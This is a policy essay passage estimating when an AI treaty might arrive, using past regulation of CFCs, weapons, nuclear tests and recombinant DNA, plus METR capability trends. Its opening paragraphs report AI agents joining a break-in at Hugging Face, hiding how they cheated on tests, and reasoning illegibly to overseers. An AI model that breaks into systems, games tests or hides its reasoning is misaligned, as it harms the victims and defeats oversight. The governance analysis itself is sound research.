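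People disagree about whether the incidents of 2026 count as a disaster. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, called them "our warning shots" at a hearing on 30 September. Another witness told the senators that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and that agents had spent days hiding how they cheated on their tests. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos was more restrained, saying that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier but not necessarily creating new ones. In one case, an AI system guided an attacker toward the controls of a Mexican water utility and tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

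Compared with Bravo, the Hugging Face break-in was a near miss. Outsiders could trace the harm to its source, but nobody fell ill. American politicians still reacted quickly. Within the month, members of the House unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It had not become law by early December. The Senate saw separate inquiries, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026). Even without a catastrophe, 64% of Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, according to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026).

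### Cheap substitutes

The people bound by each rule lost fairly little by complying. Spray-can makers could switch to pumps, the nuclear powers could test underground, and armies that gave up germ weapons already had more useful ones.

The Montreal Protocol is a harder case, because it also covered refrigeration and air conditioning. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that most of the work on substitutes followed the treaty. She searched American patents and scientific articles for 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. She estimated that the protocol raised the number of patents by about 400% and of articles by about 500%, or by 135% and 180% using a second method. At least one substitute seems to have come before the treaty, however. Dialogue Earth, an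 environmental news site, reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

Patents on CFC substitutes rose gradually after the Montreal Protocol was signed, rather than jumping immediately, which suggests that firms had not been hiding finished inventions. Chemists had known the substitute molecules for decades, but manufacturers expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and shelved them while regulation seemed unlikely. DuPont's early patent is therefore compatible with Dugoua's results. The treaty helped create the affordable substitutes that people often credit with making it possible.

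Some uses of AI are easy to replace. An employer can read job applications without software, for instance. A replacement for the most capable models would have to work as well as they do and be something people can reliably monitor. Hobbhahn told senators that one OpenAI model had already reasoned in language that researchers could not fully understand, and that they had no reliable solution. A binding rule might make companies look for one, as it did for CFCs, but AI researchers have nothing as definite as the short list of promising molecules that chemists had in 1987.

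### A small number of actors

Three governments finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days of talks, while any of 44 states can hold up the complete ban. Trade talks have also taken longer with more countries involved. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 countries 91 months (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*).

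Rules don't always come faster when fewer parties are involved. Dozens of delegations accepted the ban on germ warfare within nine days of General Sosnkowski's appeal, while the first law on illegal social media posts took more than eight years, even though a handful of companies ran the main networks. Small numbers can even make agreement harder. Cihon and colleagues warn that talks tend to drag on when a few states have much more at stake in a technology than the rest, as they do in AI.

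Only a few companies train the most capable models, but people disagree about whether that makes AI easy to govern. *Exploring known unknowns* contrasts the small group of academics at Asilomar with a global industry driven by private money. Vermeer's answer depends on how the technology develops. If dangerous AI needs large resources and hardware that governments can monitor, a structure like the one for nuclear technology might suit it. If it becomes widely accessible, genetic engineering is the closer comparison. Both conditions could hold at once, since training a leading model takes far more hardware than running a copy.

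### Legal powers already in place

American agencies and the British government issued their early rules under existing laws, and the NIH attached its guidelines to grants it was already paying. *Exploring known unknowns* treats existing law as the most consistent predictor of a quick response to AI and uses Italy's privacy order against ChatGPT as its main example.

However, a government may leave such a power unused. From 1977 the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate any use of CFCs that threatened the stratosphere, but it issued no rule on uses other than sprays until 1988. An existing power also covers only what the existing law covers, so Italy could act only on personal data and the US Department of Agriculture only on plant pests.

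At the Senate hearing, chairman Josh Hawley favored applying an ordinary principle of liability to AI, "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, agreed that negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws might already apply, but he expected confusing case law and asked for a new statute. Criminal laws usually require proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an autonomous program. The courts may soon have to decide some of these questions. On 29 September a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking the court to order the company to keep its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

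The EU now has the powers but lacks many of the accompanying technical standards. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the official standards for high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

### Checking compliance

The ability to check compliance seems to affect what a rule covers, and how well it works, more than when it arrives. Two cases do suggest that verification speeds agreement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned the explosions that other countries could easily detect and exempted most of the rest, and the chemical weapons talks made little progress while the Soviet Union refused inspections. But governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention quickly because they gave up on inspection, and the complete test ban is still not in force despite its excellent monitoring network.

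*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) studied five arrangements for controlling technologies with both civilian and military uses, and concluded that verification is essential. Its cases also show the limits of verification. Inspectors confirmed Iran's violations only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear program in 2002.

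Whether outsiders can verify a large AI training run is one of the main disputes about an AI treaty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that states could eventually do it in six largely independent ways:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data center's power use
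- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the chip features and devices until researchers make substantial progress. In November 2026 Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more testing.

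*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and lists several criticisms of the analogy, including that AI is digital and hard to detect. Part of the disagreement is about what inspectors would check. Vermeer argues that physical assets are much easier to govern than nonphysical ones, which suggests that a data center with thousands of chips would be easier to govern than a stolen copy of a model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect count of computing operations would not prove that a model was safe. AI verification is roughly where seismic detection of nuclear tests was in 1958, when experts had a detailed plan and results from one contained underground test.

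### Rivalry

Rivalry helps explain the long waits for a verified ban on chemical weapons and for a complete test ban. The biological treaty fits this explanation too, because it moved quickly once the main armies saw little use for the weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban nine months after nearly going to war. Commercial rivalry even helped the Montreal Protocol, because American producers wanted their European competitors to face limits too. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that Britain's ICI, one of those competitors, also came to support binding rules.

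Rivals seem willing to accept limits that leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both sides were vulnerable.

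*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI will be harder to restrain than any of these weapons because its military and economic value reinforce each other. American senators disagree about China's likely behavior. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that controls the internet so tightly would let autonomous agents operate unchecked. China's 2023 rules on generative AI support his view for public services, but they exempt research and companies' internal use, where much of the competition takes place.

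Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Her proposal still depends on verification, because each side must know what the other is doing.

There are too few cases to separate these causes. The American spray ban had a cheap substitute, few producers, existing legal powers, easy checks and little rivalry, while the Chemical Weapons Convention had almost none of these advantages. Six causes, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 14 rows, and several of those concern the same rule. The cases are enough to disprove a simple claim, such as that governments act only after a disaster, but not to rank the causes.

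### Narrow rules first

The rules that came quickly were usually narrow. They covered one use of a substance, one group of researchers or one environment, and broader rules came much later.

| Hazard | Narrow rule | Years | Broader rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | American ban on most sprays | 4.3 | Near-total ban in developed countries | 21.5 |
| Gas | Ban on use in war | 12.8 | Verified ban on possession | 82.0 |
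| Germ weapons | Ban on use in war | About 4 | Ban on possession, without inspection | About 51 |
| Recombinant DNA | NIH guidelines for its own laboratories and grantees | 2.8 | Deadline for European national laws | 18.1 |
| Nuclear tests | Ban in the air, in space and under water | 9.6 | Ban on all tests | More than 72 |

The AI Act is at most a partial exception. The EU adopted this broad law a little over three years after it was proposed, but the prohibitions, which cover a few practices, applied first, and the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the postponement only bought time, because the law still demands too much of high-risk systems. Consumer groups wanted the high-risk rules to apply on schedule.

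Cihon and colleagues describe a related choice between breadth (how many states join) and depth (how much the rules demand). The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement included few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. For military AI, Cihon and colleagues discuss the option of several small treaties that powerful states might accept one at a time, on subjects such as testing standards for autonomous weapons.

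Starting with a narrow rule is a good strategy only if the rule can be strengthened later. Dugoua argues that the first Montreal cuts made firms invest in substitutes, which lowered the expected cost of the stricter cuts that followed. The partial test ban removed the most visible part of the problem and gave each original member a veto over changes. A narrow AI rule, such as California's reporting law, could lead to stricter rules as the Montreal cuts did, or it could stay narrow like the test ban.

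### Voluntary pauses and later law

Voluntary pauses preceded binding rules for germ weapons, recombinant DNA and nuclear tests, with different results. President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons hastened the treaty banning them, which states began signing less than three years later. The biologists' 1974 moratorium hastened the NIH rules, but companies' voluntary compliance with those rules helped take the place of a wider law. The pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 collapsed in 1961, and a record year of tests followed. Since the 1990s, governments' separate decisions to stop testing have partly taken the place of the complete ban and may have made ratifying it seem less urgent.

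A broken promise can also lead to a law if someone measures the failure. Germany passed its law on illegal posts within months of tests showing that Twitter had removed only 1% of those reported to it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did so. Vermeer compares such appeals with the earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering experiments. Unlike the biologists, however, the leading AI companies depend mostly on private money, so a pause not followed by a law or treaty would last only as long as each company believed its competitors were keeping to it.

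## What base rate the durations give for AI

In the earlier cases, the median time from the first credible warning to a treaty in force was 14.5 years. For AI, that could mean a treaty as early as 2029 or as late as 2044, depending partly on choices unrelated to AI.

### A survival estimate by hand

Four of the hazards have a treaty in force that limits them. The wait was 9.6 years for atmospheric nuclear tests, 12.8 for the use of gas in war, 14.5 for CFCs and 30.0 for recombinant DNA. Two more hazards have no treaty in force. No treaty covers social media's effects on children's mental health, 15.7 years after the pediatricians' report of March 2011. The complete test ban, which would end underground tests, is still not in force 72.8 years after the Bravo test.

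The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, keeps these unfinished cases in the count for as long as their records run. It estimates S(t), the share of hazards that still have no treaty t years after the warning:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

There is one bracket for each waiting time up to t at which some hazard got a treaty. In each bracket, n is the number of hazards still under observation and without a treaty just before that time, and d is the number that got one at that time. A hazard that still has no treaty when its record ends counts toward n until then, and dropping it does not change S.

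| Years since the warning | What happened | Hazards still waiting just before | Multiply by | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Partial Test Ban Treaty in force | 6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 12.8 | Geneva Protocol in force (gas) | 5 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 14.5 | Montreal Protocol in force | 4 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 15.7 | Record for social media stops | 3 | – | 0.50 |
| 30.0 | Cartagena Protocol in force | 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
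| 72.8 | Record for underground tests stops | 1 | – | 0.25 |

The median is 14.5 years, the first point at which S falls to 0.50 or below. S then stays at exactly 0.50 until 30.0 years, so any figure from 14.5 to 30.0 years divides the hazards equally well, and some statistical software would report the midpoint, about 22 years.

The result is firmer if the count for social media starts with Twenge's study of November 2017. The social media record then ends at 9.1 years, before any of the treaties, so only five hazards remain when S first falls. S drops to 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and finally 0.20, passing one half at 14.5 years.

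The ban on germ warfare is not in the table because it came in the same protocol as the ban on gas. Adding it as a separate case, at about four years, also leaves the median at 14.5.

### Other starting dates and national rules

The median depends more on the choice of starting dates. The next table gives the median for later and earlier dates, and then for first national rules.

| Version | Completed waits in years | Unfinished waits in years | Median |
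|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 9.6, 12.8, 14.5, 30.0 | 15.7, 72.8 | 14.5 |
| Later starting dates | 3.6, 9.6, 12.8, 27.2 | 3.5, 72.8 | 12.8 |
| Earlier starting dates | 14.5, 18.2, 28.5, 30.0 | 15.7, 81.4 | 28.5 |
| First national rule, five hazards | 4.3, 4.9, 8.4, 8.7, 10.2 | None | 8.4 |
| First national rule, three technologies | 4.3, 4.9, 8.4 | None | 4.9 |

The later starting dates are the ozone hole paper for CFCs, the 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA and the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory for social media. Counting from the ozone hole paper shortens the CFC wait by 11 years but changes the median by less than two years, because a median depends more on the order of the waits than on their size. The earlier starting dates, which are the Trinity test for both nuclear cases and the 1899 Hague declaration for gas, double the median. They are worse starting points than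 the ones in the main count, because the Trinity warnings were secret and nobody had tested gas shells by 1899.

The count of national rules excludes weapons and nuclear tests because the governments that would have written the rules were causing the hazard. Three of the five remaining hazards come from social media. Counting social media once, from the first warning to the first law, lowers the median from 8.4 years to 4.9. These figures measure the time until the first country acted. A particular country can take far longer, as Congress has with social media and children.

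AI already has a binding rule in the EU AI Act, so what remains to forecast is a treaty. The Act entered into force 10.1 years after Bostrom's book, which is slower than either national median, and 1.2 years after the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which is faster than either.

### Applying the estimate to an AI treaty

No treaty yet limits the development of the most capable AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how such a treaty might work and when it should end, describes efforts to reach one as "still in very early stages". The case is therefore right-censored, at 12.4 years counting from Bostrom's book or 3.5 years counting from the 2023 statement. Adding 14.5 years to the date of the book gives January 2029, and adding it to the date of the statement gives late 2037.

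The first of these dates needs correcting because AI has already gone longer without a treaty than the shortest wait in the sample. The corrected share is S(t) divided by S(12.4), the chance of still having no treaty at t given that there was none at 12.4 years. In the main version, S(12.4) is 0.83, and the corrected share is 0.80 after 12.8 years, 0.60 after 14.5 and 0.30 after 30.0. It therefore first falls below one half at 30.0 years, in mid-2044. If the record for social media starts in 2017 instead, the corrected share reaches exactly one half at 14.5 years, and the median is January 2029 again. Researchers disagree about when there was first good evidence on teenagers and social media, and that disagreement moves the forecast for AI by more than 15 years.

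A sample this small cannot support a precise forecast. Suppose that the wait for an AI treaty comes from the same distribution as n completed waits, and put all n + 1 of them in order. The new wait is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It falls outside the range of the others only if it is the shortest or the longest, so the probability that it falls inside is

1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

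With four completed cases, there is a 60% chance that the next wait falls between 9.6 and 30.0 years, a 20% chance that it is shorter and a 20% chance that it is longer. A range with a 90% chance of containing the next wait would require 19 completed cases.

The same reasoning can include the two unfinished waits, since both have already lasted longer than 14.5 years. A new wait could fall in any of seven positions among the six, three of them below 14.5 years, so the chance of a longer wait is 4/7, or 57%. The conventional 95% interval around S at 14.5 years runs from about 10% to 90%, so the data rule out very little.

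### The direction of the biases

More cases would help only if they were chosen fairly. A list of famous hazards makes the typical wait look too short because it tends to omit cases like nitrous oxide, which the Montreal Protocol still does not cover. Adding nitrous oxide as a seventh hazard, with a wait of more than 50 years so far, raises the median from 14.5 years to 30.0.

Most of the hazards in the sample also proved real. Recombinant DNA is a partial exception, since the original fear faded and the eventual treaty dealt mainly with a different one. Evidence for a true warning tends to accumulate, which gives governments more reason to act, whereas a false warning may, rightly, never lead to a treaty. Nobody knows whether the warning about catastrophic AI is true, so the sample probably underestimates the wait for a treaty on it. The European review of false alarms can't be used to correct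 for this, because it did not measure how often warnings are wrong.

Hindsight usually makes the wait longer, because people find earlier warnings afterward. After an AI catastrophe, for example, they might date the warning to Norbert Wiener's remarks in 1960, which would already make the wait 66 years. But hindsight can also shorten the wait if people count from a memorable shock, such as Ypres or Bravo, and leave out the quieter warnings before it.

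Leaving out the unfinished cases would lower the median only slightly, to 13.7 years, but it would make long waits look much rarer. The completed cases alone suggest that every hazard gets a treaty within 30 years, whereas the survival estimate is that a quarter still have none by then. That estimate assumes that an unfinished case has the same prospects as any other hazard that has waited as long. This isn't true of the complete test ban, because any one of nine states can keep it from entering into force.

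The wait also depends on which rule counts as the end point. Gas took 12.8 years to reach a ban on use, but 82 to reach a verified ban on possession. An AI treaty with inspections is therefore likely to take longer than the median. Most of these biases make waits look too short, so 14.5 years is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Whether AI belongs in the sample

In the main count, no treaty entered into force in under nine years. A forecaster who ignores this base rate has to rely on a story about how a treaty would come about, and such stories often leave out the years in which nothing happens. Someone who expects an AI treaty two years after a serious accident may be right, but ought to explain why it would come faster than the treaty on fallout did after the Bravo test. Guest explains an estimate of about four years from alarm to signature by assuming that leaders would be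 frightened enough to hurry.

AI probably doesn't belong to any past class of hazard. CFCs did not change between 1974 and 1989, so diplomats could spend 15 years working on the same chemicals, but the AI models that exist when a negotiation starts may be obsolete before it ends. AI also poses several hazards at once. A treaty against loss of control would do little about surveillance or biased courts, so governments may need as many agreements for AI as they have needed for weapons. AI could also change the speed of diplomacy, for instance by helping inspectors analyze what they find.

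AI's novelty is a weaker reason to reject the base rate than it seems, because every hazard in the sample was once new. Before the ozone negotiations, for example, no government had negotiated over a gas that harmed people through its effects on the stratosphere. If AI does come from a different distribution, the 60% figure no longer holds and the range should be wider in both directions, but that does not make a short wait more likely. The base rate is still a useful first guess about a treaty, provided that the forecaster reports the wide range and not just the median.

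### What forecasters expect

Forecasts about AI specifically are not much more optimistic. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a set of questions on a public forecasting site, gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 25% by 2035. These forecasts predate the summits of late 2026. The survival estimate gives about a 40% chance of some treaty by 2030, and the same by 2035, if the count starts in 2014. If it starts in 2023, the chance is zero by 2030 and 17% by 2035.

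The Metaculus question sets a stricter condition than the survival estimate, because it requires both the United States and China to join. Of the four treaties in that estimate, only the Montreal Protocol bound both countries within 20 years of the warning. China never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States has not joined the Cartagena Protocol, and it ratified the Geneva Protocol 60 years after the gas attack at Ypres. Given this stricter condition, 16% by 2030 seems reasonable and perhaps a little high.

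Foreign-policy specialists are also pessimistic. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that drew 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents predicted how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, with full coherence meaning that all major countries would follow common, enforced rules. On the published 100-point scale, where low scores mean little coherence, the median was 29 and more than 80% of respondents were below 50. Only 5% thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI.

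The respondents saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding treaty with more members. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. Brandt and Segal did not ask how likely a treaty was, and their sample was narrow. About 84% of respondents lived in North America, and among those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older.

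National restrictions look much closer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts that closed on 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count as such a restriction because the models were already public, but it is another example of a government acting quickly under existing law.

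The same experts forecast roughly when the kind of alarm that Guest's estimate depends on might come. They gave a median 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, they thought it as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies about a 30% chance by then. Such an event might not persuade the United States and China to negotiate, and if it did, the treaty would still take years.

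In *Governing rapid technological change*, European specialists rated the most desirable policies, such as a larger role for citizens, as less probable. They agreed that whether a law lasts will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details.

### Regulatory lag and the pace of AI

During the 15-year wait for a CFC treaty, more gas reached the stratosphere, but by 1974 chemists could already calculate roughly what it would do there. When AI regulation is delayed, the technology itself can also change. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this change by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and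 colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks.

The EU postponed its high-risk rules for listed uses by 16 months. At METR's rate, that delay covers 16 ÷ 3.6 = 4.4 doublings:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) = 2^(16 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 22

By this measure, models could complete tasks 22 times as long at the end of the postponement as at the start. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) had estimated 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 196.5 days for the full period since 2019. The table shows the growth in task length at all three doubling times over the 16-month postponement, the eight months the EU took to pass it, and Guest's four years.

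| Delay | Growth at 196.5 days per doubling | Growth at 130.8 days | Growth at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU amendment, proposal to entry into force | 2.4 times | 3.8 times | 4.9 times |
| Postponement of rules for listed uses | 5.6 times | 13 times | 22 times |
| Guest's four years | About 170 times | About 2,300 times | About 10,000 times |

Even at the slowest rate, task length would grow a lot in the time the EU's fastest piece of AI legislation took. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from today's 27 hours to about a trillion years in fourteen and a half years. The trend must slow down or lose its meaning long before then, so it is not a sound basis for projections over a typical wait for a treaty.

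Even over 16 months, growth in the length of tasks AI can complete does not necessarily make it more dangerous. The postponed rules mostly concern products such as hiring and credit software, and a biased filter for job applications does the same harm whether or not another model can write longer programs. Task length matters more for the rules on the most capable models, which the EU did not postpone.

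METR's tasks also cover a narrow range, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people whose completion times are used to measure the tasks know about as little of the project beforehand as a new employee would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes models easier to train.

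Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at such tasks too. The newest were "borderline above the bar", compared with clearly below it a year earlier.

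*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's models managed on real internal work and 41 times what Google's managed. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If the work that matters for regulation resembles those companies' daily research, a factor of 22 is far too high.

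Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for a model. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked, but this matters less for today's horizons, which are well above 30 minutes.

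The doubling time holds up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by up to 10%, horizons would grow by a factor of between 16 and 31 over 16 months.

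Growth could also be faster than the trend. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (discussed in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

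The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible before 2030. It calls the resulting difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may establish rules that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that the technology keeps changing while the evidence comes in.

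Some AI rules already in force, including the EU's duties for systemic risk and California's SB 53, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. A threshold can therefore become a worse measure of capability even if nobody delays the law. The AI Act lets the Commission revise the EU threshold without new legislation.
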